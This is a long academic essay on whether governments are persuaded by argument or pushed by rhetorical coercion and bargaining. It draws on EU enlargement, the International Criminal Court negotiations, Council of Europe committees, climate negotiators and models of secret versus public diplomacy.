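In the early 1990s only three of the Community's twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment to enlargement. Germany stood to gain from trade with its neighbours and from stability on its border. Britain's Conservative government apparently hoped that a larger Community would be a looser one. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland received much of the Community's farm and regional spending and would have to share it with poorer newcomers. Economists estimated that without reform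 the newcomers would increase the budget by a fifth to two-thirds. France feared that Germany would gain influence. Schimmelfennig calls the supporters "drivers" and the reluctant members "brakemen".

The candidates could not force the EU to admit them. Most did 40 to 65% of their trade with the EU, while EU members on average did no more than 5% of their external trade with the candidates. Closing their markets would therefore have hurt the candidates much more than the EU. Germany could not threaten to go ahead without the other members either, since more than half its trade was with them and only 9% was with the East.

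The first result was as expected. The association agreements that the Community began to sign in December 1991 opened trade, with exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal and steel, which were the goods the candidates could sell. The agreements mentioned membership only as the candidates' own goal. Yet in June 1993 the member governments promised that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998 they opened negotiations with five of them. Bargaining power had not shifted in between. Nobody had compensated the reluctant members for agreeing either, because the members had not yet settled the reforms that would decide who paid for enlargement.

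Schimmelfennig's explanation is "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. The Community had said since the 1950s that it was open to every European democracy. During the Cold War this required nothing of it, because the countries in question could not apply. After 1989 they could, and they asked the Community to keep its promise. Hungarian ministers pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite economic problems. The British prime minister Margaret Thatcher said in 1990 that "we can't say in one breath that they are part of Europe" and then keep them out of the club. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, mocked governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

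Schimmelfennig explains why each of the brakemen's three possible replies failed. They could reject the norm, but their own membership rested on it. They could attack the people who invoked it. This might work against Britain, whose motives were suspect, but not against Germany, which wanted closer integration as well as enlargement, and certainly not against Václav Havel, the dissident who had become the Czech president. Or they could say that the candidates were not ready to join. That was true in the early 1990s, but the drivers agreed and were asking only for a commitment to admit the candidates eventually.

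So the brakemen stopped objecting in public. Each step they accepted was small or would not burden them soon, and each made the next one harder to refuse. According to the memoirs of his adviser Hubert Védrine, the French president François Mitterrand felt that resisting the Germans and the candidates was morally awkward for him. In its 1991 treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, France declared its support for their membership in the Community, but it still blocked any commitment by the Community itself. The Hungarian prime minister then said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word.

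Schimmelfennig says this is not persuasion, because people under such pressure usually keep their interests and only refrain from acting on them. His best evidence is the brakemen's behaviour on other matters. He cites Alan Mayhew's account of the summits, according to which governments hardly discussed the goal of accession but fought hard over minor trade concessions. A government that had come to want enlargement for its own sake might have been more generous with those concessions.

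It might also have haggled anyway, since someone who agrees that a thing is needed may still argue about his share of the bill. Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence of anyone's motives, and that silence is often the main sign that rhetorical action has worked. But a delegate may say nothing because he has no defensible reply, because he has come to agree, or because he expects to block the whole thing later, when it starts to cost money. Schimmelfennig thinks it helped that the brakemen did not expect to have to honour the promise for a long time.

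The Community's change of course is also hard to classify. Schimmelfennig allows that some members sincerely believed in the norm, had been tempted to ignore it, and corrected themselves out of shame when someone pointed this out. These governments changed course because they saw that a reason applied to them, which is close to persuasion on most definitions. Others did so because they feared for their reputation, and the same speech could move one minister for the first reason and his colleague for the second.

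Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, think scholars should stop trying to sort such cases. They consider persuasion problematic both in theory and as something to study, and argue that rhetoric often works as a form of coercion. In their model, a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public. The claimant describes the issue and says what follows from that description. The opponent can dispute either, but only with arguments the public will tolerate. An opponent who has no such arguments must give way, whatever he believes.

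Krebs and Jackson's example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men the state has conscripted since the 1950s. Druze leaders argued that people who serve in the army deserve the same treatment as other citizens who serve. Israeli politicians had long praised military service as the mark of a good citizen, so they could say little in public against the claim. Krebs and Jackson need to know only what the two sides said and which replies the public would have accepted, and a researcher can study both without guessing whether any politician became more sympathetic to the Druze.

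This advantage makes the theory hard for Deitelhoff to rule out. Once most governments at the talks were discussing justice for the victims of mass murder, a delegate who publicly defended his government's freedom from prosecution would have looked terrible. So rhetorical coercion predicts, as persuasion does, that support for a strong court will rise in public speeches and that the justifications will change. Ruling out payments and threats doesn't separate the two explanations either, because Schimmelfennig also ruled those out and reached the opposite conclusion from Deitelhoff about which one remained.

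Other evidence from Rome fits rhetorical coercion less well. If opponents of a strong court had no publicly acceptable argument left, they should also have fallen silent on the Security Council's role, yet about half of the positions coded in 1998 still did not favour limiting it. The United States also argued openly against the treaty. Governments could evidently still oppose parts of the treaty in public, and many that could have kept quiet spoke in favour of an independent prosecutor. Some of them may have wanted credit with campaigners and friendly states, but the claim that every government was coerced still seems too strong.

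Deitelhoff had written of "islands of persuasion", settings in which argument matters more than it usually does in world politics. The political theorist Dirk Jörke makes the broader complaint that even these settings cannot completely escape power, which also shapes the negotiation itself. In the case of the court, one might ask who chose the speakers at the regional conferences and who paid for the flights. Those arrangements wouldn't show that the officials who attended were wrong to believe what they heard, but they do mean that the officials heard one side at greater length.

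### Testing persuasion against its rivals

Moravcsik's main objection to research on persuasion is that it seldom tests persuasion against serious alternative explanations. Nearly every theory expects governments to hold ideas that match their actions. He compares ideas to telephones, which European governments needed in order to integrate their economies, though nobody thinks telephones caused integration.

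He illustrates the problem with the spread of free-market policies in Europe from 1980. Many of the politicians sincerely came to believe in markets. Their new beliefs may have produced the policies, or new technology and foreign competition may have made the old policies too expensive, with the beliefs following. Politicians may also have changed policy first and encouraged the ideas afterwards to justify it. Interviews would show much the same sincere belief in all three cases.

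Moravcsik then matched each of Checkel's five conditions with a rationalist prediction. A listener in a new situation listens more closely to arguments because information is worth more to him there. A respected member of his group persuades him because the two have similar aims and a long record of dealing honestly with each other, or because agreeing is a condition of admission to the group. Serious reasoning works when the speaker backs it with a payment or a sacrifice that shows he means it. A private meeting works when it gives more influence to people who already favour agreement.

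If Moravcsik is right, finding persuasion under Checkel's conditions does not show which theory is correct. But the pairs are not all as equivalent as he suggests. Checkel would expect a speaker who reasons patiently with his listeners to do better than one who lectures, even if the patient speaker pays them nothing and makes no sacrifice to prove his good faith. Moravcsik's alternative gives no reason to expect this. A researcher could look for such speakers, or compare meetings in which the same government made the same offer in different ways. Moravcsik wanted Checkel to sharpen his conditions in this way until they led to different predictions.

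Checkel replied that Moravcsik was wrong to separate the conditions for persuasion from the interviews and documents. In his view, researchers use the conditions to decide where to look for persuasion, and the interviews and documents to help judge whether it took place. This is a fair description of how to study a single case, but it does not answer the point about de Gaulle. A researcher can look in the right place, find a sincere change of mind and still be wrong about why the policy changed. Explaining the policy change requires a comparison, ideally with a government that faced the same incentives but did not hear the argument. Such comparisons are rare in diplomacy, although comparing several negotiations, as Ulbert and colleagues do, can partly make up for this.

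Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, goes further than Moravcsik and doubts that any method can identify persuasion, because genuine persuasion is "neither observable nor knowable". Scholars who follow Habermas say that persuasion occurs when the better argument wins. Since they cannot observe this, they decide for themselves which argument was better and call it persuasion when that argument prevails. For example, a scholar who approves of international courts will find persuasion when governments come to support one, but might have looked for pressure if the same governments had turned against it.

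She adds that seemingly objective criteria only hide the problem. A scholar who says that an argument is better if it could apply to everyone, for example, has already taken a moral position. The theory began as an account of open-ended debate in which anyone might be wrong. Hanrieder thinks it has become an account of how to bring governments into line with norms that scholars chose beforehand. She suggests studying how people justify themselves in practice and get others to accept their justifications, rather than asking which argument is better.

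This criticism is serious when researchers study only changes they welcome, as they largely have. Human rights, land mines and the criminal court are all cases where most academics liked the outcome. A convincing body of research would also include cases where argument led governments to conclusions most scholars dislike. Walsh's study of the North Atlantic Treaty is a partial exception, because the argument it examines was for a military alliance and he judged Britain's credibility without deciding whether its case was morally better.

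However, the claim that persuasion is unknowable seems overstated. Nobody can observe beliefs directly, but juries still decide whether a killing was intentional, and Kelman could separate conviction from pretence by removing the reasons to pretend. Researchers can use this method without judging whether the argument was good, but only once those reasons have gone. A researcher who studies a treaty shortly after it is signed will therefore be too early to use it.

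Risse replies that the sceptics make too much of sincerity at the outset. Argumentative entrapment, his term for the pressure on a delegate to accept what follows from his own words, resembles Schimmelfennig's trap but does not end with the delegate's silence. A government that jails its critics may first deny that other countries have any right to judge it. When pressure grows, it signs a human rights treaty or frees a few prisoners, hoping to end the complaints. The dispute then becomes whether it is keeping a rule it has accepted. Its officials have to answer detailed charges with evidence, and in time some may start to mean what they say.

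If Risse is right, pressure and persuasion can be stages of the same process, and it is a mistake to ask which of them explains the result. His account is plausible for human rights, where the same governments and campaigners deal with each other for years, but less so for a conference that lasts five weeks. It is also easy to abuse, because a scholar who believes in persuasion can treat every insincere concession as an early stage of a real change of mind. To support the account, a researcher would have to show that officials went further than the pressure required, for example by disclosing abuses that nobody else had discovered.

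Shaming also works only if the target cares what the people doing it think. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, returned to Schimmelfennig's theory after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine had applied to join the EU five days into the war, and its president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, constantly appealed to the EU's own values. Leuffen and colleagues found that the theory still held up well, but that its limits needed to be defined more carefully because politicians who reject liberal norms had grown stronger. Rhetorical coercion couldn't silence the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, because he was happy to be seen opposing membership talks with Ukraine. In December 2023 the other leaders could agree to start the talks only because he left the room.

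### After the audience leaves

For some decisions that are hard to reverse, it hardly matters whether a government has changed its mind. Most of the Central and Eastern European candidates joined the EU in 2004, and the EU has no procedure for expelling a member. The governments that favoured enlargement needed to keep up the pressure on reluctant ones only until every parliament had ratified the accession treaties. After that, a government that still thought enlargement was a mistake could do little about it.

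The criminal court is different, because it depends on its members to fund it every year and to arrest suspects who enter their territory. If governments had voted for it in Rome only because they had no respectable argument against it, their support should have weakened when opposing the court became easier or supporting it became more burdensome.

Soon after the International Criminal Court's treaty came into force in July 2002, the United States asked governments to sign agreements that they would not hand over Americans to the court. It threatened to end military aid to members that refused. About a hundred governments signed, including many that belonged to the court. Other members refused and lost the aid. Their refusals are better evidence of conviction than any speech at the Rome negotiations, because they gave up aid to keep their position. Even so, some may have cared more about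 their standing with Europe than about the court.

Deitelhoff found that the EU's members supported the court more actively after 1998 than before, even as American opposition turned into obstruction. By 2008 all of them except the Czech Republic had ratified the treaty. She attributes this partly to regular consultation among their diplomats and partly to the fit between the court and principles they already shared, such as the rule of law. She thinks both encouraged members to deliberate and persuade each other even when this conflicted with a member's short-term interests. Goodman and Jinks could explain the same facts by acculturation, because a government that consults its partners every week would be uncomfortable being the only one to disagree with them. To tell persuasion from acculturation, one would need to see whether a member still supported the court once its partners no longer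 cared.

Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 and the Philippines left in 2019, both after its prosecutor began to examine alleged crimes by their security forces. The Philippines' departure reveals very little about whether its government believed in the court when it joined, because the country joined in 2011 under Benigno Aquino and left under Rodrigo Duterte, whose police were under examination.

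## Are governments easier to persuade when an issue is new and uncertain?

It is hard to show afterwards that a government changed its mind, so it would help to know beforehand where to look for persuasion. Checkel's first two conditions suggest looking at new or uncertain situations and at novices.

The two conditions often occur together, but they don't have to. A diplomat who has defended one policy for thirty years and has just seen it collapse has good reason to listen to new arguments, but also has a lot to unlearn. A newly appointed minister may have no settled views on an issue and still have no reason to study it.

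Checkel thinks that each condition makes an official more likely to be convinced, but that even when both hold, someone still has to talk to him. Rationalists, by contrast, can explain why novices learn quickly without referring to conversation.

### The arithmetic of a novice

Suppose two officials, a novice and a veteran, want to know how often dual citizenship helps immigrants settle in a country. Both start with an estimate of 0.5, but the novice is guessing, while the veteran has followed the subject for years. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of the successes and failures a person has seen, and the person's estimate is a / (a + b). The novice holds Beta(1, 1), which means he considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The veteran holds Beta(20, 20), roughly as if he had seen forty cases and half had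 gone well.

Both now read reports on ten countries, eight of which found that dual citizenship helped. Each adds the new cases to the old ones:

Novice: (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 0.75

Veteran: (20 + 8) / (40 + 10) = 0.56

The veteran is right to give ten new cases less weight, because he has already seen forty. He would need 200 reports with the same share of successes to reach 0.75.

A crisis can have a similar effect to inexperience. If the veteran decides that the world has changed so much that only a tenth of his experience still applies, he starts from Beta(2, 2), and the ten reports raise his estimate to 0.71.

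But a novice is also easy to persuade back. If an opponent now produces ten more reports, eight of them unfavourable, both officials return to 0.50, the veteran after a small change and the novice after a large one. A government that accepted an argument because it knew little about the subject may drop it when it hears an opposing one.

The officials in this example could have read the reports on their own. Checkel did not compare novices who only read the evidence with novices who also discussed it with a good speaker, so he could not show that conversation adds anything.

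Walsh also thinks uncertainty is not enough, and his study of the North Atlantic Treaty fits this view. After the talks on Germany collapsed in December 1947, American officials and members of Congress considered several responses, including more economic aid, a promise by the president to defend Western Europe, and an alliance of Europeans alone. Their uncertainty did not favour any of these, and Walsh credits Bevin with putting an Atlantic alliance at the centre of the debate. In August and September, before the collapse, Canadian ministers and officials had suggested a regional defence organisation and received no concrete reply. The timing suggests that uncertainty helped Bevin get a hearing, although Britain was also a more important ally than Canada.

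### Ukraine's novices and Germany's veterans

Checkel's own evidence comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In the 1990s it produced treaties on nationality and on national minorities, which encouraged governments to integrate immigrants faster, protect minority languages and be more tolerant of dual citizenship. Checkel chose Germany and Ukraine as his cases because he expected them to differ. He interviewed 85 people involved in debates on these subjects, and asked those who had taken part in small meetings to rank coercion, bargaining, imitation and persuasion as descriptions of what had happened there.

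German citizenship law still rested on a 1913 statute that tied citizenship to descent, an idea the postwar constitution kept. To become German, immigrants had to give up their old citizenship, which many were unwilling to do. Churches, trade unions and liberal newspapers campaigned for change. In 1992 activists in Berlin started a petition for dual citizenship that gathered over a million signatures, and in their information sheet they called Germany "an international exception". These campaigners were already convinced, and the leader of a Turkish organisation in Berlin was thrilled to have "additional ammunition" when Checkel showed him a draft of the nationality treaty.

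Older politicians did not change their minds, and in the autumn of 1997 the chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was still warning against giving way on dual citizenship. Checkel doubts that such opponents were protecting the welfare budget, because resident foreigners already received many of the same benefits as citizens and hardly anyone made that argument. Several younger members of Kohl's party said they had begun to rethink the issue after discussions with immigrant groups. Voters replaced Kohl's government in September 1998, and early in 1999 the new government passed a law that allowed dual citizenship for a limited period, after which people had to choose one nationality. Checkel attributes the law mainly to a new generation of politicians. He adds that Germany might have liberalised without the Council, since employers and rights groups usually organise better than voters who oppose immigration.

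Ukraine had become independent only in 1991, and it had few experienced officials because Moscow had made the major decisions in Soviet times. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's office, was an academic who had studied constitutional law and local government, while his German counterpart had worked on citizenship for many years. In June 1993, a commission headed by Boris Tarasyuk, the first deputy foreign minister, began work on Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe. It met out of public view for two years, and Tarasyuk, whose own preferences were unclear, used it to collect advice at home and abroad.

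Council staff discussed the options calmly with these officials, without lecturing them. Most people Checkel asked described the talks as persuasion, and Chaliy spoke of "changing people's minds". Ukraine adopted a civic definition of citizenship, which does not depend on ethnic descent, and gave its minorities a good deal of cultural autonomy. It put both principles into its 1996 constitution. Some nationalists disagreed, but power was so concentrated that a few officials could have a large effect.

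A rival explanation is that a country next to Russia would adopt whatever rules the West liked. Checkel replies that much of the learning happened in 1993 and early 1994, when Ukrainians were still debating neutrality. Ukraine chose closer ties with the West only after Leonid Kuchma won the presidency in July 1994. Minorities made up over a quarter of the population, which gave Ukraine its own reason to consider liberal rules. But Croatia, Hungary and Latvia dealt with their minorities in different ways, so having large minorities did not dictate the policy.

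This reply is only partly convincing. Tarasyuk's commission existed to get Ukraine into the Council, so its members had a reason to agree with the Council's experts whatever they thought of the arguments. The dates also weaken the reply. Ukraine's first citizenship law, passed in October 1991, covered people who lived there permanently regardless of their ethnicity, and its law on minorities followed in June 1992. The experts may have influenced later amendments and the constitution, but Ukraine had chosen an inclusive definition before the commission first met.

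The comparison also applies different standards to the two countries. Much of the German case is about dual citizenship, which Ukraine's 1996 constitution did not accept either. On that question, Ukraine's novices were no more open than Germany's veterans, perhaps because so many Ukrainians could have claimed a Russian passport.

By the late 1990s Ukraine had gone from one of the Council's successes to one of its problems, with disputes over citizenship for Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language and the death penalty. Checkel thinks this happened because officials had failed to build the bureaucracy needed to carry out the new laws, not because they had changed their minds back. With so little pressure from campaigners or the press, they had few incentives to build it. Scholars call this involuntary noncompliance. Ukraine did not sign the treaty on nationality until 2003 or ratify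 it until 2006, according to Wikipedia's *Ukrainian nationality law*.

By Checkel's account, Ukraine met all five of his conditions, and as he warned, two cases cannot show which condition made the difference. Separating their effects takes more cases, like those Ulbert and colleagues collected. The best evidence on novices in his study may be the contrast between Kohl and younger members of Kohl's party, who worked in the same political system and heard the same campaign, though the younger members may have been more liberal to begin with.

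The Ukrainians also had some beliefs already. Checkel writes that they found it easier to say what Ukrainian identity was not, namely Russian or Soviet, than what it was. That made them more receptive to advice from Western Europe. In terms of the earlier example, Chaliy may have begun closer to Beta(4, 1) than to Beta(1, 1), with little experience but an estimate of 0.8.

### Uncertain about what?

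Chaliy also faced a different kind of question from the officials in the example. Reports from other countries can show whether dual citizenship helps immigrants to settle, but not whether a Russian speaker in Kharkiv should count as a full member of the Ukrainian nation. Checkel (1999), in *Sanctions, Social Learning and Institutions*, an earlier draft of the study, argues that officials often have to discover their interests before they can pursue them. The Americans of 1947 already knew that they wanted to stop a hostile power from dominating Europe, and were unsure only how to do it.

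The arithmetic explains why officials who are uncertain about facts should respond to evidence, but not why officials who are uncertain about their interests should respond to an argument about who they are or what they owe to others. Checkel relies mostly on Ukraine for that second claim, so the evidence for it is much thinner.

### How climate negotiators treat a forecast

Researchers can test the claim about facts more directly. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) compared 217 policymakers at the Paris climate summit, more than half of them active negotiators, with 140 European business students who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation. Each participant estimated the chances that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. The researchers then showed participants what climate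 models forecast for one emissions path and asked them to estimate the chances again, assuming that path.

Like the novice and the veteran, the students and the policymakers started with similar estimates but differed in how confident they were. The policymakers' median confidence was 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. The policymakers also stayed closer to their first estimates. 19% of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly, compared with 25% of the students, and 18% of the policymakers did not change any of their four answers.

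Confidence cannot explain everything, though. Negotiators and other policymakers at the summit were about equally confident, but the negotiators ended up further from the forecasts. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been wary of giving answers that conflicted with their country's position. If so, a delegate may stop being open to persuasion on a new issue as soon as his government has a position on it, even if he still knows very little about it.

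The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of Checkel's hypothesis. The students differed from the policymakers in many ways besides experience. Some policymakers may have doubted that emissions would follow the given path, and so answered a different question from the one asked. Only 18% of respondents gave first estimates that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

The participants only looked at a chart; nobody argued with them. Policymakers moved closer to the forecasts in three of the four temperature ranges when the chart showed each model's result as a separate dot, as well as the average and the range. The chart's design made no significant difference to the students. So even experienced officials can change their views, and the way someone presents the evidence can affect how much weight they give it.

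### Analogies, wishful thinking and delay

People are usually quick to compare a new issue with something they know, and they may make up their minds on that basis before anyone has examined the evidence. After the communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, Bevin told the Americans that the same could happen in Western Europe. The analogy gave them a vivid picture of a danger whose size they could not measure. It may have been a good analogy, but a bad one can persuade in the same way, and anyone who argues later is no longer addressing a novice. Checkel's hypotheses don't specify how long someone remains a novice.

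Uncertainty also makes it easier for people to believe what suits them. Bosetti and colleagues cite work by Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory on how imprecise ranges encourage this. If a forecast runs from two to four degrees, an oil exporter can plan for two and a low-lying island for four, both citing the same report. Before seeing any forecasts, the policymakers in Paris from vulnerable countries and emerging economies gave a higher probability to warming of more than 4°C. Their interests may have influenced them, or those with most to lose may have studied the worst case more carefully.

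A government that is unsure also has a good reason to wait. One more unfavourable report would lower the novice's estimate from 0.75 to 0.69, but the veteran's only from 0.56 to 0.55. The novice can therefore expect to learn more from next year's evidence, and may prefer to see it before committing. Marshall was willing to listen some time before he was willing to act. In January 1948 he warmly supported a European pact but wanted to defer deciding whether the United States would join.

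A crisis may make people rethink a policy without pushing their government in the direction the speaker wants. Young, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), gives the example of the northern fur seal, which the United States and other countries had long managed under a treaty. The seal population fell sharply in the 1980s, and many American campaigners concluded that the treaty was inadequate. Observers widely believe this is why the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty.

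Checkel's 1999 draft also raises the question of whether anyone can identify a crisis in advance. If scholars notice a crisis only when a policy has changed, they will always find that crises change policies. They would need to define a crisis beforehand, for example as the loss of half a fish stock within five years, and then count how often governments kept their existing policies when one occurred.

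### Agreement without persuasion

Uncertainty may also make new issues easier to settle, even if argument persuades no one. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn 1995) describes "institutional bargaining", in which governments look for rules they can all accept without knowing the full range of possible gains and losses. It contrasts this with deals between parties who know fairly well what each option would bring them.

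Oran Young, in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), uses the term "veil of uncertainty" for whatever makes it hard to predict how an institution will affect one's interests over time. He takes the idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Governments behind this veil know who they are but not how the institution will affect them. In the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", people choose rules without knowing even their own place in society.

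Suppose a new industry will end up in one of two neighbouring countries, and its smoke will drift into the other. Filters would cost the country with the factories 4, and without them its neighbour would suffer damage of 10. If each country thinks it has an even chance of getting the factories, it expects to lose 2 on average with a rule that requires filters and 5 without one, so both want the rule. Once the factories have opened, the country that has them would save 4 by having no rule, and it will resist one unless its neighbour pays. The two governments could easily have agreed earlier, without either persuading the other of anything.

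So a quick agreement on a new issue is not good evidence for Checkel's hypothesis. The two explanations also imply opposite strategies for a speaker. On Checkel's account, uncertainty helps because officials want information and a speaker can supply it. Behind the veil, however, information can prevent agreement. An expert who showed exactly how each country would fare might persuade the likely winners but drive away the likely losers. One can test the explanations by looking at what governments do when they learn that they are the losers. A government that agreed only because it could not predict its losses should then want to reopen the treaty, whereas one that came to believe the rule was right may keep to it despite its losses.

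The opportunity is temporary on either account. Levy and colleagues note that an issue is often on the international agenda for two decades or more before governments agree on a treaty, as happened with Antarctica. By then officials have positions to defend and companies know what they stand to lose. In a fast-growing industry such as AI, this may happen much sooner. Governments can partly avoid this problem by agreeing early on weak rules that they can revise. The first rules on the ozone layer and on pollution in the Mediterranean and the Baltic were far too weak, but the agreements kept governments working on these problems, and governments strengthened the rules as they learned more.

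## Do closed meetings persuade better than public ones?

An official with few settled views may be easy to convince, but he also has to be free to say he has been convinced. If his minister or a newspaper will hear about it, he may keep defending a position he no longer believes in. This is one reason Checkel's fifth condition is a private meeting with little politics in it. But there is also a respectable case that governments give better reasons in public.

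### Two claims about an audience

James Madison helped to draft the American constitution at a convention in Philadelphia, which met behind closed doors in 1787. He later said that if the delegates had spoken in public, they would have felt bound to stand by their words, and the convention would not have produced a constitution. LSE's *The trade off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* cites him as an early source for the worry that openness stops governments from changing position.

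The EU's Council of Ministers, where national ministers adopt European laws, used the same argument in court. According to Kleine's *Negotiating with your mouth full*, *The Guardian* challenged the Council in 1994 for refusing to release documents. The Council replied that its members often have to move from their positions, "perhaps to the extent of abandoning their national instructions", and could not do so if the public might read the minutes. The court ruled that the Council had to weigh each request properly.

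The social theorist Jon Elster is the best-known defender of public debate. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster 2000) compares the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of spectators. Elster argued that a speaker with an audience is ashamed to say "this is good for me", so he looks for a reason that could appeal to everyone. Elster calls this effect the civilising force of hypocrisy, because the reason constrains the speaker even if he doesn't believe it.

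Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, a French version of an earlier essay, discusses how self-interested speakers use such arguments. Suppose a country with many small boats and a few trawlers wants to keep foreign trawlers out of a shared sea. Its delegate says in public that heavy nets destroy the seabed. A size limit just above his own largest trawler would obviously serve his own fleet, so he proposes one that bans some of his own boats too. If someone later points out that his country's dredgers also damage the seabed, he faces what Risse calls argumentative entrapment.

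Checkel is sceptical in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, asking how a speaker comes to believe an argument he first used cynically, and what evidence there is that this ever happens. This is a fair objection to the claim, made by some human rights scholars, that public talk changes minds. Elster makes a weaker claim in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, that publicity brings about behaviour consistent with impartial motives, "if not impartial motives" themselves. On his argument, the delegate has to accept a rule on dredgers whether or not he has come to care about the seabed.

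So Checkel and Elster could both be right, because privacy may make it easier for people to change their minds even though publicity makes it harder for them to act selfishly. Elster also concedes that an audience can inflame passions while restraining self-interest, and that an assembly's designer may not know how to balance the two effects.

### Two committees in Strasbourg

Checkel's evidence comes from the two expert committees that drafted the Council of Europe's treaties on national minorities and on nationality. Both consisted of government representatives and specialists.

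Members of the committee on minorities spent its five years trading concessions from fixed positions and rarely tried to persuade each other. Checkel blames early politicisation, as the war in Bosnia and events within the committee had quickly hardened their positions.

*"Going Native" in Europe?* (Checkel, 2001) follows a committee on nationality that met 17 times between 1992 and 1997, for two or three days at a time, with 25 to 35 people in the room. Nationality seemed a relatively dull subject, and the committee spent much of its early time on how to streamline immigration procedures. The real debates took place in a working party of no more than ten, which discussed whether a person should be able to hold two nationalities. A 1963 treaty had treated dual nationality as something to prevent. At least two members of the working party changed their minds. Three interviewees, without prompting,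 named the Swiss, Italian and Austrian representatives as the people who had changed others' views by argument.

After some 34 days of meetings over nearly four years, one member of the working party still thought that Europe had no business redefining nationality. The full committee also came under pressure over dual nationality. One representative boycotted several meetings and hinted that his or her country might withhold its contribution to the Council's budget. When the committee had to settle the final text in late 1995 and 1996, it turned to bargaining. The treaty it produced allows dual nationality without requiring states to accept it.

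Checkel concludes that small size and low politicisation helped persuasion. His evidence on size comes mostly from inside the nationality committee, where he found more persuasion in the working party than in the full meeting. But, as he points out, the working party also included several of the members who already thought in the most European terms. Ten committee members chosen at random might have argued less well.

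The comparison is little help in judging the effect of privacy, because Council of Europe expert committees normally meet in private. The Bosnian war affected the committee on minorities even though it met behind closed doors. The nationality committee benefited because hardly anyone outside was interested in its work. People who cared about European citizenship were watching Brussels, where the EU was introducing its own version. Governments can't decide whether the public takes an interest in a subject, even when they close the meeting.

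### Who argues in the EU's working groups?

In *Safe Enough To Argue?* (2007), the Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin drew on evidence from many more people. He used a survey of representatives from all EU member states in the working groups that prepare the Council of Ministers' decisions. The survey covered six senior groups, including the ambassadors' committee and the committees on foreign policy and police cooperation, and five junior groups on military affairs, agriculture, the environment, tax, and competition and growth.

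Naurin's main difficulty was that bargainers give reasons too. Suppose a delegate says that a ban on a pesticide would ruin his country's beet farmers. He may want his colleagues to conclude that the ban is a mistake, in which case he is arguing. Or he may want them to know what he needs so that they can offer him a five-year delay in return for his vote, which Naurin calls cooperative bargaining. A transcript would look the same in both cases, so Naurin asked representatives why they had given reasons, and his results depend on their honesty.

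Naurin found that arguing was common, especially in intergovernmental policy areas, such as foreign and security policy, and among the most powerful and best-connected states. In the later version of the study, *Most Common When Least Important* (2009), he explains that governments argued more in these policy areas because less was at stake. In foreign policy, each government could usually block a decision it disliked, and the outcome was seldom a binding law. In areas such as farming or the environment, a government could be outvoted and bound by the result. Delegates can follow an argument to its conclusion when losing it would do little harm, but as stakes and political pressure rise, they become less willing and less able to argue.

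The finding about powerful states fits this explanation, because a delegate from a large country with many allies can be fairly sure the discussion will not end in disaster for him. The finding fits less well with Risse's hope that arguing would mainly help states with little else to bargain with. Kaniok (2021) also found, in a later study of Council working groups, that a state's power affects how its delegates communicate.

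Safety may not fully explain the difference between policy areas, though. Delegates may also argue more about foreign policy because every government has a veto, so they can't outvote opponents and have to convince or pay them. Both explanations predict the same survey answers, but they differ on treaties. If safety matters more, delegates should argue less when a treaty carries serious obligations. If the veto matters more, they could keep arguing even when the stakes are high, as long as every government has to agree.

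Naurin measured how often people argued, not how often they persuaded anyone. Weaker states might argue less but change more minds when they do. Like Checkel, he compared private meetings only with each other, so his results show that privacy is not enough to make people argue, but they don't show whether it helps.

### What happens when the doors open

A change in the rules is more informative, because the same body works first in private and later in public. In 2004 the political scientist David Stasavage modelled how publicity should affect negotiators. In his model, voters are unsure whether their representative shares their aims. If they can watch him negotiate, he may make excessive demands to prove that he does.

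In a made-up example, a moderate demand always produces a deal worth 6 to the country. A tough demand produces a deal worth 10 half the time and no deal otherwise, or 5 on average, so the moderate demand is better. But voters think half of all ministers are disloyal, meaning too eager to please foreigners, and disloyal ministers always make the moderate demand because they dread a breakdown in talks. A loyal minister gains 2.5 if voters are certain he is loyal, 1.25 if they think the chances are even, and nothing if they are certain he is disloyal.

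If voters can watch, and take toughness as proof of loyalty and moderation as proof of the opposite, the loyal minister compares:

Tough: 5 + 2.5 = 7.5

Moderate: 6 + 0 = 6

He makes the tough demand, although both he and the voters would prefer the moderate deal. When talks are closed, voters learn only whether there was a deal and cannot judge how good it is. If both kinds of minister make the moderate demand, voters learn nothing about the minister from a deal, and the loyal minister gets 6 + 1.25 = 7.25. If he made the tough demand, voters might take a breakdown as proof of loyalty, but half the time there would be a deal and they would learn nothing. He would get 5 + 1.875 = 6.875 on average, so he makes the moderate demand. The voters get a better deal but don't find out which kind of minister they have.

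*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith, reaches a similar result for cases where a negotiator's skill is in doubt. In public meetings, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled. Nobody's aims change in either model, so neither is about persuasion, but both explain why a negotiator might ignore a good argument in public even when he agrees with it. Naurin makes a related point against Ulbert and Risse, who had written that an audience makes negotiators stick to fixed preferences. He thinks publicity may fix only the positions negotiators take, rather than their preferences.

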